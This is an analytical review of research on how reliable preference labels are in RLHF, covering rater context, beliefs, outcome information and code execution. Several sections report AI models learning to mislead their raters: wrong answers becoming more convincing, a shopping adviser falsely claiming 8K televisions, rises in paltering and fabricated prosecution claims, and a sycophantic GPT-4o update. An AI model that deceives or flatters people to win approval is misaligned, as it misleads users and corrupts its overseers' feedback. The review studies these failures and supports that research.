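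They then fixed the set-up for the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to 50%. In another run, they kept the new model and prompts but cut the stories again. Accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the training score rose.

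The programming task had milder versions of the same problem. Roughly a third of the problem descriptions were too long for the model's input, so their endings were cut off. Programs were limited to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense code that raters found hard to read.

Wen and colleagues replied that the limits were part of the design. They argued that real raters cannot check a long article in a few minutes, so a reward model without the article is in a similar position. They also said that popular training software commonly truncates long inputs, and that they had never prompted, trained or explicitly rewarded the model to deceive anyone. They accepted that people could reasonably disagree about what counts as "unintended".

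The reply is only partly convincing. A person with three minutes and the passage is short of information but can still search for a quotation or read the key paragraph, and the reward model could do neither. Cutting the language model's input also has nothing to do with the limits of raters. *The Policy Cliff* cites the result as a flaw "inherent in standard RLHF pipelines", which is more than the experiment can support. The experiment is better evidence about training in which neither the language model nor the reward model has access to the truth.

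In the repaired run, Chandna and colleagues tested only one of the three settings, with limited computing power, and did not repeat the human study. The 72% accuracy rate doesn't measure how convincing the remaining 28% of answers are. Suppose raters approved 47% of wrong answers before training and 70% afterwards, as in the original. Wrong but approved answers would then fall from 24% of all outputs (0.51 × 0.47) to 20% (0.28 × 0.70). Raters would be more likely to approve any given wrong answer but would approve fewer overall, because there would be fewer of them. The run with shortened stories doesn't rule out the original effect either, since the score would also rise while accuracy stayed near chance if arguments were becoming more persuasive but no more correct.

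The criticism also doesn't change the finding that people approved more of the trained model's wrong outputs, even if the training was artificial. The critics question how often ordinary training produces such outputs and how large the effect would be.

### Later evidence

Nobody appears to have repeated the human part of the experiment with a stronger model. The closest work from 2025 and 2026 mostly uses AI raters instead of human ones, so it is easier to run but gives weaker evidence about people.

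In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two small Llama models as shopping advisers, with a larger model playing the customers. When customers rated the advice straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose throughout training while the real value of their purchases fell below zero, so they would have done better to buy nothing. In one example, the trained adviser claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer wanted, when neither did. The adviser had the full product details, so missing information doesn't explain the false claim. The customer could not check it, and the training score depended on the customer's impression.

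*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar trade-off. After RLHF, the share of answers with the top satisfaction rating rose by 48%, to more than 80%. On a shopping benchmark, unverified claims rose by 55.6% and paltering (misleading people with true statements) rose by 57.8%. On a benchmark of political questions, both rose by about 4%, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the task.

In a more extreme case, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, had models act as prosecutors in historical London trials and rewarded them almost entirely for raising an AI juror's belief in guilt. Training against a juror that started out doubtful raised the number of invented claims from about one per trial to more than six. Invention was less common after training against a neutral juror, which suggests that making raters more sceptical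 without giving them a better way to check claims could add to the pressure to fabricate. Honest methods such as logical argument were also associated with larger shifts in belief, but the reward did not favour them over dishonest ones. Adding penalties for misleading tactics and guidance on acceptable ones gave a better balance.

Choosing among a model's outputs can have a similar effect without further training. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo, a much stronger model than those in Wen and colleagues' study, argue for an assigned answer. They generated up to 16 versions of each argument and kept the one most likely to persuade. With a single adviser, an AI judge became less accurate as the arguments became more persuasive, because selection helped arguments for wrong answers more than arguments for right ones. When two advisers argued against each other, more persuasive arguments made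 the judge more accurate.

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in deployed products trained on user feedback. They consider hired raters importantly different, but hired raters have biases too. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of Anthropic's preference data that found raters were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's existing beliefs. It also notes that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become so flattering that it was unreliable.

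## Telling raters who is asking and what they need

A rater with plenty of time may still be unable to say which answer is better, because that can depend on who asked. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the query "Is coffee good for you?" Suppose one answer is a readable list of benefits, such as antioxidants and alertness, and the other is duller but warns that caffeine can raise blood pressure. A rater who sees only the query might reasonably pick the first, but a rater who is also told that the user has hypertension has a clear reason to pick the second.

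Malaviya and colleagues call such queries underspecified. They sampled 3,580 queries from five datasets used to evaluate language models and had GPT-4o classify them, with more than one label allowed per query. It labelled 76% open-ended, 19% subjective and 18% incomplete. The 76% figure overstates the problem, because a request to explain something can be clear and still have many good answers. In a stricter test, three language models unanimously classified 1,881 of the queries (53%) as needing more context.

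### Context as follow-up questions

The team presented the missing context as questions a chatbot could have asked before answering, with the user's replies. For the coffee query, the question is whether the user has hypertension, and the reply is yes. For a five-day trip to Switzerland, the questions cover the budget, the preferred activities and who else is coming. Language models wrote up to ten questions per query, about nine on average, each with several possible replies. GPT-4o then chose one reply to each question so that the imaginary user was consistent.

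In a check of 154 queries, most human reviewers considered 76% of the questions important and 90% of the sets of replies realistic. About a quarter of the questions may therefore have added requirements that didn't matter much.

The experiment had three settings:

- **No context.** The models answer the bare query, and raters see only the query and the answers.
- **Context for raters.** Raters judge answers to the bare query but also see the follow-up questions and replies.
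- **Context for both.** The models write new answers using the context, and raters see it too.

Human raters compared three pairs of models. For each pair and setting, three people judged each of 100 queries, for 2,700 judgments in total. The software assigned settings at random, and pay was based on an assumed seven minutes per query.

Only the comparison between the first and second settings isolates the effect of information on labels, because the answers are the same in both. The third setting also tests how well the models tailor their answers.

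### Which changes exceed the sampling error

These are the majority verdicts of the human raters:

| | No context | Context for raters | Context for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o wins | 40.2% | 40.9% | 52.8% |
| Gemini-1.5-Flash wins | 48.8% | 50.5% | 33.0% |
| Tie | 11.0% | 8.6% | 14.3% |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet wins | 58.8% | 45.9% | 55.6% |
| Llama-3.1-405B wins | 37.5% | 36.5% | 24.4% |
| Tie | 3.8% | 17.7% | 20.0% |
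| Gemma-2-27B wins | 38.8% | 36.7% | 49.4% |
| Jamba-1.5-Large wins | 54.1% | 50.0% | 34.5% |
| Tie | 7.1% | 13.3% | 16.1% |

Giving context only to the raters did not change which model led in any pair. The leader changed in two pairs when the models also had the context. Those reversals are weak evidence that raters change their minds when they learn more about a user, because GPT-4o and Gemma may have used the context better than their rivals did.

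The samples are small. Malaviya and colleagues left out queries on which the three raters gave three different verdicts, and the percentages imply that 80 to 93 queries remained in each setting. If two models win shares $a$ and $b$ of $n$ queries, the standard error of the lead $a - b$ is

$$\sqrt{\frac{a + b - (a-b)^2}{n}}$$

For GPT-4o and Gemini without context, this is about 10 points, so the 95% interval around Gemini's lead of 9 points extends 20 points either way. Gemini may not have been ahead at all. Comparing two settings adds their errors together:

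| Change from no context | Size in points | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's lead over Gemini, context for raters | −1 | −29 to +27 |
| GPT-4o's lead over Gemini, context for both | +28 | +1 to +56 |
| Gemma's lead over Jamba, context for both | +30 | +2 to +58 |
| Claude's wins against Llama, context for raters | −13 | −28 to +2 |
| Claude–Llama ties, context for raters | +14 | +5 to +23 |

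Only the rise in ties is clearly larger than the sampling error. The two reversals barely exceed it, and they are less trustworthy because they are among the most striking of many possible comparisons. The fall in Claude's wins could be chance. The change for GPT-4o and Gemini is tiny, but its interval includes large changes in either direction, so context may still have had an effect. These intervals treat each setting as a separate sample, and matching the same queries across settings would probably narrow them somewhat.

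More ties make sense if both answers ignore the user's situation. A rater who knows the user has hypertension may consider two lists of coffee's benefits equally useless. But ties did not rise in every pair, and overall win rates can't show how many individual verdicts flipped.

### Agreement between raters

Malaviya and colleagues measured agreement as the share of the three raters who gave the most common verdict. When only the raters had context, agreement rose by 4.3 points for GPT-4o and Gemini, 5.3 for Claude and Llama, and 2.7 for Gemma and Jamba, but none of these rises was statistically significant. The only significant rise among human raters was 8.7 points, for Claude and Llama when the models also had context.

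Pooling the pairs gives a slightly more positive result. With context, agreement for raters alone rises by an average of 4.1 points, with a rough 95% interval of 0.7 to 7.5 if all 300 comparisons are independent. Context probably helped raters agree slightly more.

The measure also overstates agreement, because three raters who give three different verdicts still score 33%. Based on a calculation from the published figures, two raters gave the same verdict on the same item about 45% of the time without context and 50% with it. People choosing at random among three options would match at least a third of the time. Individual raters therefore disagreed with each other around 50–55% of the time, and knowing more about the user barely lowered this noise floor.

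Even a larger rise would not have shown that the labels became more accurate, because there were no reference labels to compare them with. But context does make the idealized verdict easier to define, because "Which answer is better for someone with hypertension?" is a clearer question than "Which answer is better?"

### What the checklist may have changed

Raters also explained their choices. GPT-4o sorted their reasons into surface (such as style, tone, length and formatting) and content (such as correctness, relevance and whether the answer fitted the context). When raters had context, the share of surface reasons fell by 5 to 7 percentage points.

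Some of that drop may come from how the reasons were sorted. Follow-up questions are often about length or format. A rater who likes an answer because it uses bullet points gives a surface reason. If the context includes the user's preference for bullet points, the same rater can make the same choice and say that the answer fits the context, which counts as a content reason.

Raters with context also had to mark whether each answer met each requirement before giving an overall preference, while raters without context gave only the preference. The experiment therefore compares a quick overall judgment with one made after both new information and a checklist. The checklist may have improved judgments by making raters read more carefully, but it may also have led them to count requirements instead of weighing them. Suppose the coffee drinker has nine requirements. Answer A meets eight but ignores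 the hypertension, while answer B meets only five but handles the hypertension well. A count favours A, though B is the safer answer. Raters were free to overrule the count, but they had just produced it and might have wanted to be consistent.

Agreement was higher when the two answers met different numbers of requirements. When only the raters saw the context, agreement was 79–82% on those items, compared with 71–75% on all items. That fits the idea that people partly relied on the number of requirements met, although answers that meet more requirements are often better anyway. Adding a group that read the context without filling in a checklist would help separate the two explanations.

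The instructions for language models used as judges encouraged counting even more strongly, telling them to check every follow-up question and then choose the answer that met more of the requirements. Five LLM judges per pair evaluated all 1,881 queries. Without context, GPT-4o lost to Gemini by 39.1% to 53.0%, but it won by 53.7% to 46.0% when only the judges had context and by 68.1% to 31.8% when the models had it too. Ties fell from between 5% and 8% to less than 1%, whereas people mostly called more ties. With this many queries, chance cannot explain such large changes, but the instructions might. The LLM judges also agreed with each other more, by 8 to 11 points when only the judges had context, as expected when judges are told to apply the same counting rule.

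People sometimes react to context more than LLM judges do. In *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity* (2026), details such as a name brand raised people's creativity ratings but left the models' ratings almost unchanged. People may have been wrong to respond to these details, since a brand name doesn't make an idea more original.

Two later studies gave LLM judges context for safety judgments like the one about coffee. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) had an LLM judge score chatbots' health and financial advice on a seven-point safety scale, with and without a profile of the user. For highly vulnerable users, the profile lowered the typical score from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). Including as many as five personal details in the user's question did not fully close the gap, so judges would still need information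 about the user even if chatbots had more of it. Nobody checked the scores against human experts, though, so the lower score may not be the right one. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) compared LLM judges with reference labels and found that context about the request consistently improved their accuracy on one dataset but made no significant difference on another.

### Judging answers to one's own questions

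The users in Malaviya and colleagues' study were imaginary, so nobody could ask them which answer they wanted. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people judged answers to their own past questions, so they already knew the context. When models were instructed to use personal facts only where they would meaningfully help, people preferred the personalized answer slightly more often than the plain one (43.3% of comparisons against 40.6%). When models were encouraged to personalize as much as possible, people preferred the plain answer more often (49.3% against 34.6%).

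An LLM judge that could see the same personal facts chose personalized answers more often than users did. On 291 pairs where users had a strong preference, GPT-5.2 chose the personalized answer 67.2% of the time, while users chose it 45.0% of the time. The judge matched users' choices in about 58% of cases, and always picking the plain answer would have matched 55%. This suggests that LLM judges told to reward the use of context, as in Malaviya and colleagues' experiment, may reward more of it than users want.

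In the same study, extra information also changed a reward model's labels without improving them. The model, which is widely used, chose the personalized answer in 19.6% of pairs when it had only the question and the answers, and in 81.1% when it also had the personal facts. At least 61.5% of its labels therefore flipped, but its accuracy at predicting the user's choice fell from 58.8% to 52.9%. These figures come from pairs in which personal facts had made a large difference to the answer, so the effect would probably be smaller on ordinary pairs.

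*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) also used real conversations, but three outsiders decided which facts about a user should affect the answer to a new question. Each marked about 20% of these facts as relevant, while language models marked 40–60%. The models agreed with each other more than the people did (average kappa 0.60 against 0.43), but agreement between models and people was only 0.30. A language model's checklist may therefore contain many items that people would ignore. The human raters also considered 54.6% of the personalized answers no better than generic ones.

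Outside raters can misjudge what a user wants, even after reading a profile of that user. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) found a related problem when outside raters labelled the emotions in other people's posts. Their agreement with the writers' own labels ranged from a kappa of 0 to 0.45. If a label should reflect what the user wanted, asking the user avoids this problem, but users may miss factual errors or unsafe advice.

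### What raters believe about the system

Raters may also be influenced by what they believe about the AI they are helping to train. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, explain why this can be reasonable. Suppose an agent can take a safe route worth 0 points or a risky one that leads to a second decision, where the right move earns 10 points and the wrong one loses 10. If the agent makes the right move with probability $p$, the risky route is worth

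$$10p - 10(1-p) = 20p - 10$$

The risky route is better only if $p$ is above one half, so two raters who want the same outcome can prefer different routes because one trusts the agent more.

The team tested this with videos of a simulated self-driving car. Before the task, it primed two groups, meaning it showed them videos intended to influence their later judgments. One group watched the car drive safely and overtake a slower vehicle, and the other watched it drift across lanes and crash. A control group watched neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each with a faster drive and a more cautious one, both legal.

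People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than people who had seen the safe drive ($p = 0.015$). The effect size, Cliff's delta, was 0.31. If we pick one person at random from each group, the one who saw the crash will be more cautious 31 percentage points more often than the reverse. Neither group differed significantly from the control group, so the experiment doesn't show which video had the effect. The analysis excluded 113 of the 259 participants in quality checks and another eight to make the groups equal. It also used only answers that people gave with extreme confidence, so the result may not hold for less certain labels.

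The two groups judged the same clips, but their labels differed depending on which video they had seen. Both videos gave information about the car, but at most one could fairly represent how it would usually drive. There is no reference label to show which group was closer to the right answer. We would expect this pattern when labels depend on the source of information instead of converging.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, deliberately changed people's labels without trying to change what they valued. Raters compared short routes taken by a vehicle in a simple game. One route might collect more points during the clip, while the other showed better decisions and left the vehicle better placed to reach its goal. Training raters to judge by points or by the quality of decisions moved their choices toward the rule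 they were taught. Rewording the question also shifted choices in some settings. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) found that written arguments can also shift judgments. In one condition, AI-written reasons lowered people's average plausibility rating on 69% of items and raised it on 2%.

Dandekar and colleagues argue that raters should ideally believe whatever leads to the best agent after training, which usually means judging its abilities realistically. They tested this with simulated raters and an agent crossing a grid with dangerous squares. When the agent never moved at random, it averaged 7.9 after training with raters who assumed it was perfect, compared with 3.5 for raters who assumed it would move at random half the time. When it did move at random half the time, the pessimistic raters produced the better score, −7.4 compared with −8.5. But accurate beliefs did not always work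 best. With 10% random moves, the agent averaged 3.1 with raters who assumed it was perfect and 1.5 with raters who held the correct belief.

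## Judging again after the idea or code has been carried out

Even raters who know exactly who is asking may have to guess what will happen when someone acts on an answer. A promising research proposal may fail when someone tries it, and a tidy program may crash. Thinking longer improves these guesses only up to a point, because some relevant facts don't exist until someone runs the experiment. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) compared expert judgments of research ideas before and after other experts carried them out.

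The ideas came from an earlier study by the same three researchers, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024). Natural language processing specialists wrote some of the ideas, and an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated the others. Experts who did not know the source of each idea judged the AI ideas more novel than the human ones but slightly less feasible. The researchers acknowledged that even experts find novelty hard to judge, and proposed carrying out the ideas as a better test.

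### Assigning and carrying out the ideas

Each participant in the new study chose preferred topics from a list of seven, such as factuality, safety and coding. The team randomly assigned them an idea on one of those topics, written by either a person or the AI agent, without revealing which. This let participants work in areas they knew without picking the ideas that looked best. Of 66 recruits, 43 finished, 19 with human ideas and 24 with AI ideas. One dropped out because the idea was too vague to carry out, and the rest left for personal reasons.

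Participants had three months to run the experiments and write a four-page paper, and spent about 103 hours on average. They could change experimental details, such as the datasets or the existing methods used for comparison, but not the proposed method. Without this rule, a skilled researcher could have repaired a weak idea, and reviewers would have scored the repaired version. Participants listed every change, and the team checked the lists. On average, participants made 2.9 changes to human ideas and 3.1 to AI ideas.

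Then 58 reviewers, who did not know where the ideas came from, read the papers and code. They wrote 181 reviews, four or five per project, and spent an average of 52.5 minutes on each. Two of their scores were controls for whether participants had treated human and AI ideas alike. Reviewers rated faithfulness to the original idea at 6.48 out of 10 for human ideas and 6.42 for AI ideas, and rated the code at 3.58 out of 5 for both.

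So careless implementation probably doesn't explain the AI ideas' later scores, but the controls don't rule it out. Participants spent less time on AI ideas than on human ideas (94 hours against 113), and reviewers rated the resulting projects lower for soundness (4.73 against 5.38). The soundness question covered both the choice of experiments and how well the participant carried them out, so the lower score could reflect a flaw in either the idea or its execution.

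### Scores before and after

All scores are on a scale from 1 to 10:

| | Human ideas | AI ideas | Extra fall for AI ideas | p-value of the extra fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 | 1.04 | 0.025 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 | 1.84 | 0.001 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 | 1.83 | 0.003 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 | 1.35 | 0.004 |

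After the ideas were carried out, scores for AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for human ideas on all four measures. AI ideas went from significantly ahead to behind on every measure, but the final gap was not significant when each idea counted as one data point (p-values from 0.175 to 0.586). The average human idea did not do well either, since an overall score of 4 on the reviewers' form means rejection by a major AI conference.

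Si and colleagues also ran a test that counted each of the 181 reviews separately, and human ideas scored significantly higher on everything except novelty. But reviews of the same paper share its strengths and weaknesses, so they are not independent evidence about whether AI ideas are worse in general, and the test with one data point per idea is safer to rely on.

The extra fall in effectiveness is the sum of two differences:

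$$\underbrace{1.17}_{\text{AI lead before}} + \underbrace{0.66}_{\text{human lead after}} = 1.83$$

Most of it is therefore the lead that AI ideas had on paper. Si and colleagues argue that comparing each idea with its own earlier score removes differences in quality between ideas and makes the effect easier to detect. That works only if early and late scores are closely related. If both sets of scores have variance $\sigma^2$ and their correlation is $r$, the variance of the change is

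$$2\sigma^2(1-r)$$

which is smaller than $\sigma^2$ only when $r$ is above 0.5. The actual correlations were near zero, so subtracting the early scores probably added noise. The result is significant because the AI ideas' initial lead makes the combined difference large. It is good evidence that the lead disappeared, and much weaker evidence that the AI ideas were worse than the human ones.

### How well early scores predicted later ones

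Among AI ideas, the correlation between scores given before and after the ideas were carried out was 0.17 for effectiveness and −0.09 for the overall score. Among human ideas, the correlations were 0.02 and 0.16. The ranking of the AI ideas changed as well as their average score, because the correlation would have been 1 if every AI idea had lost two points.

If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.17 means that when two AI ideas are compared, the one that scored higher before execution would also score higher afterward about 55% of the time. In the other 45% of cases, someone who chose between them on expected effectiveness would reverse their preference label.

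Some of these reversals are noise. Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, note that reviewers in the first study agreed on only 56.1% of rankings, compared with 66.0% and 71.9% for reviewers of complete papers at two machine learning conferences. Noise in either set of scores pulls the correlation toward zero. If half the variation in each set were noise, a perfect underlying relationship would produce a correlation of only 0.5.

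The sample is also small. With 24 ideas, the 95% interval around the correlation of 0.17 runs from about −0.25 to 0.54. For excitement, the correlation among AI ideas was −0.32, so proposals rated more exciting tended to become papers rated less exciting, but that could easily be chance too. The data suggest that a few expert opinions of a proposal are a poor guide to how the finished project will score, but they can't show that the proposal's quality doesn't affect the result.

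### Why reviewers scored the ideas differently

Si and colleagues sorted the reviewers' comments by the factors they mentioned. When reviewers had only a proposal, they often assumed the method would work. One wrote that an AI idea would be exciting enough to publish if the experiments showed significant improvements. After the ideas had been carried out, almost every reviewer considered the actual results. One gave a low overall score to an AI idea for making chatbots more empathetic because it did little better than a basic instruction to show empathy.

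Reviewers of the finished papers also raised problems that had little to do with the results, such as missing comparisons with earlier methods, unusual measures of success and heavy computing requirements. A careful reader could have found some of these in the proposal. Part of the change may therefore come from having more material to examine, and reviewers might have changed their judgments that much without any experiment if they had spent more time on the proposal.

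The novelty scores are harder to explain. An experiment can't normally make an idea less new, but the AI ideas lost about a point of novelty while the human ideas lost almost none. A full paper may make it easier to see how closely a method resembles existing ones. Reviewers may also have scored every criterion lower once they saw poor results. Changes in the novelty and effectiveness scores had a correlation of 0.43, which fits either explanation.

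AI ideas also often proposed expensive evaluations that involved recruiting experts or native speakers to judge a model's outputs. Participants replaced these with automatic evaluation in six projects based on AI ideas and none based on human ideas. One reviewer praised a proposal about cultural adaptation for its planned analysis with native speakers, and a later reviewer criticised the finished paper for lacking manual evaluation. These changes explain little of the overall result. When Si and colleagues excluded the six projects, the extra fall in effectiveness was 1.87 points instead of 1.83.

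### Separating the outcome from other changes

The late scores came mostly from different reviewers, although the acknowledgements list some names on both panels, and these reviewers judged a paper written by the participant instead of a proposal. A harsher second panel would have lowered the scores of both groups, so it can't explain why AI ideas fell so much further. But the switch from proposal to paper may have affected the groups differently, for instance if ambitious plans had raised the early scores of AI proposals more. It would have helped if the second panel had scored each proposal first and then scored the idea again after reading the paper.

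Liang and colleagues used a design closer to this when they tested their shopping advisers with 200 people. Participants had to find a product that met a requirement, but they could not see the products' features, so they asked a chatbot. They then decided whether to buy and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Afterward, buyers learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again.

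One chatbot was trained on simulated customers' immediate ratings, and the other on ratings they gave after a simulated outcome of the purchase.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate, based on returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' first ratings were about equal, but their second ratings were more than a point apart. The same people rated the same conversations both times, so different raters can't explain the gap. Being asked twice doesn't explain it either, since the second chatbot's average hardly changed. Participants could not have arrived at their second ratings by thinking longer about the conversation, because their only source for the missing fact was the chatbot, which might have misled them. More time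 could at best have made them more suspicious.

Knowing the outcome can also make a judgment worse, an effect psychologists call outcome bias. In *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey of more than 2,000 people, participants rated a doctor's decision to go ahead with a risky heart operation on a scale from −3 to 3. The average rating was 1.66 when the operation succeeded and 0.88 when the patient died, although the doctor could not have known the result in advance.

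Whether outcome information improves a label depends on what the rater is asked. If the question is whether a product met a requirement or a method beat its rivals, the outcome is the answer or close to it. If the question is whether an idea was worth trying, a single failure is only partial evidence, and raters may give it too much weight. In the study by Si and colleagues, effectiveness is the first kind of question, while excitement and the overall score are partly the second kind.

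### One attempt at each idea

Each idea in the study was carried out once, by one participant. Another researcher might have written better prompts, chosen a more suitable dataset or found a bug. Random assignment evens out such differences between the two groups, but not for any single idea. The later scores are therefore more useful for comparing the two groups than as reference labels for individual ideas.

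Whether an idea seems to work can depend heavily on which AI agent carries it out. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), models proposed ways to improve the training of other models, and an AI agent wrote and ran the code. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet carried out its own ideas, 84% ran successfully on a reinforcement learning task and 90% on a task that involved training a small language model. When GPT-5 carried out the same ideas, 42% and 78% did. On the first task, half of the ideas that ran with Claude would have looked like failures with GPT-5.

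*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) warns that the ideas that work best in small experiments may not work at larger scales or on other datasets. The ideas in the study by Si and colleagues were all new ways of prompting language models, chosen because one person could test them within three months. The study's results may not hold for ideas that need large-scale training or data collection.

### Evidence from newer models

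Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and current models are far more capable. Nobody appears to have repeated the study by having people carry out randomly assigned ideas from a newer model, but several later studies have tested parts of the question.

Newer models can produce ideas that work. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, the best of 50 ideas from the open model Qwen3-235B beat the baseline solution on both tasks. But we can infer little from this about how well a typical idea works, or whether an expert could have picked out the best one beforehand.

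*HARPA* (2025) comes closer to testing early ratings. It compared a new system for generating research ideas with an older one. Experts rated the new system's ideas slightly less novel (5.98 against 6.43 out of 10), but an automated research agent successfully completed 20 of them, compared with 11 from the older system. The experts' other ratings favoured the new system, so only the novelty ratings failed to match the agent's results. Success meant that the agent could complete the experiment, which is easier than producing a good paper.

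Li and Chen tested whether a language model could recognise ideas that researchers had gone on to carry out. They took early versions of 26 ideas and, for each, compared the researchers' own next version, with its results removed, to a model's untested rewrite. The judge, a newer model, preferred the researchers' version overall in 13 pairs and the rewrite in 10. In the other 3, its choice changed when the order of the two versions changed. On feasibility it preferred the rewrite by 16 to 8. A version that was carried out isn't necessarily better than an untested one, so the 10 overall preferences for the rewrite aren't proven mistakes. But on feasibility a judge should give some credit to the version that people had managed to carry out, and this judge could not tell which version that was.

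Weak ideas may still hold back AI-generated research in some fields. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) attributed 71% of the quality gap between AI-generated and human economics papers to the ideas and 29% to execution. But it examined only finished papers, so it does not show whether experts would have overrated the ideas if they had judged them as proposals.

### Voting after running the code

Running a program is far easier than carrying out a research project, so developers can collect many more labels from people who have seen the result. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public site that adapts Arena for code. The site runs both models' programs and shows the results at the same time, so the faster model gains no advantage. Visitors can click through a website, play a game or edit the code before they vote.

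Over five months, the site collected more than 14,000 conversations with ten models. The main analysis used 4,731 votes from conversations with at least two exchanges in which the code had run. To check the quality of the votes, two programmers with more than five years of experience relabelled 470 randomly chosen sessions. They did not see the original votes, had to run all the code, and could spend up to ten minutes on each comparison.

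| | Same label | Flip rate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert and original voter | 80.4% | 19.6% | 0.61 |
| Second expert and original voter | 86.0% | 14.0% | 0.72 |
| The two experts | 83.2% | 16.8% | 0.67 |

The experts disagreed with the original voters in 16.8% of cases on average, as often as they disagreed with each other. Each percentage has a sampling error of about three or four points either way, so expertise could still have a small effect.

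There were no reference labels, so the comparison can't show whether the votes were accurate. The team recruited 15 volunteers with programming experience to supply some of the votes, and other visitors were presumably interested in code, so the voters were not a random sample of people. The agreement may not carry over to ordinary chat answers, which have no program to run.

Zhuo and colleagues say that the remaining disagreements came mainly from programs that both worked but handled inputs, errors or user interaction differently, so people who click on different things see different evidence. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reanalysed the votes and found that 27 of 66 pairs of models (41%) had win rates between 40% and 60%, excluding ties. Reliable votes can still produce such close results, because two models may be about equally good, and people also care about qualities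 such as readable code and attractive design.

Agreement isn't always so high when people judge running programs. In *WebDevJudge* (2025), two experts relabeled 100 comparisons of working websites. Their agreement with the original labels and with each other was low at first. Agreement rose once they followed a structured list of criteria, and it reached 89.7% in a later check. As with the checklists for user context, the higher agreement may not mean better labels.

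### Whether running the code changes the vote

*BigCodeArena* compares judgments made with and without execution results for language models, but not for humans. All the people in the main analysis saw the programs run, and so did the two experts. The models were scored by how often they matched the human vote. Access to execution results raised the scores of 13 of the 15 models. GPT-4o's score, for example, rose from 54.6% to 63.8%. One of the two exceptions, InternVL3-78B, fell from 57.3% to 46.8%.

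This is weak evidence that seeing code run makes people more accurate. The voters had seen the programs run, so judges who see similar results should agree with them more often even if the results make nobody more accurate. A direct test would randomly assign people to vote either from the code alone or after running it, then compare both sets of votes with the results of thorough software tests.

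The closest human experiment is small and uses an old model. In *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023) asked 17 people to work with five AI-written suggestions for each of two programming problems. For eight of them, the editor automatically displayed the values the program computed at each line. The other nine could run the code themselves but had to add print statements to see intermediate values. All six failures to judge the suggestions correctly came from this second group, three on each problem, but the difference between the groups was not significant on either problem (p = 0.206 for both).

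Three of the failures were cases of over-reliance. The task was to find the most common pair of letters in a text, choosing the alphabetically first if there was a tie, and the three people accepted programs that handled ties wrongly. One never ran the code, and the other two ran only one suggestion on the example provided and didn't notice the tie. One of them had trusted a comment in the program that described it as settling ties alphabetically. In the other three failures, people ran out of time while still checking.

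People can run a program and still not learn whether it works. The programmers in the study by Wen and colleagues could run code, but they still approved wrong programs that passed their few simple tests. On BigCodeArena, 72% of 5,557 recorded sessions of interaction with running programs lasted 30 seconds or less, and only 5.5% lasted more than two minutes. Thirty seconds may be enough to see that a page is blank or a game doesn't start, but it is unlikely to reveal a rare calculation error.

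Judging a program from screenshots takes less work than running it, and is often enough. In *EvoWeb* (2026), research engineers checked an automatic evaluator's verdicts on 300 tests of web applications. They could decide 261 cases from screenshots and a record of the evaluator's actions, and agreed with its verdict in 95.0% of them. For the other 39 they had to open the application, and agreement fell to 38.5%. These were the unclear cases, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of opening the application on an average item. *Cookie-Bench* (2026) found a similar weakness in simulations, where a screenshot can look complete although nothing responds to a click. Without video, its automatic evaluator matched people's judgments of appearance 73.4% of the time, but their judgments of whether the simulation worked only 46.7%.

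## Experts and crowd workers labelling the same answers

On BigCodeArena, experts who ran the code disagreed with the original voters about as often as they disagreed with each other. Running a program shows any rater much of the evidence, but a rater may need to know the subject to notice a mistake in an ordinary chatbot answer. MultiPref, a public dataset that Miranda and colleagues released in 2024, allows a direct comparison of experts and crowd workers. It contains 10,461 pairs of answers from six language models. Two crowd workers and two experts labelled each pair on a five-point scale, which reduces to answer A, answer B or a tie.

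*ResponseRank* describes the experts as people with a graduate degree in the relevant domain. According to *Diverging Preferences*, the project recruited its raters through the online platform Prolific and used their education to decide who counted as an expert. This method selects for schooling, not necessarily for skill at finding faults in AI answers.

Looser definitions of expertise can fail to identify better labellers. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), Prolific workers judged whether "they" referred to one person or several. Those who described themselves as experts in English were right 68.5% of the time, compared with 69.0% for the other workers and 80.8% for local students with relevant training. This was probably because Prolific's description of the expertise did not make clear that it meant linguistics. MultiPref's degree requirement is stricter, but nobody tested whether its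 experts were better at the task.

### Comparing two pairs of raters

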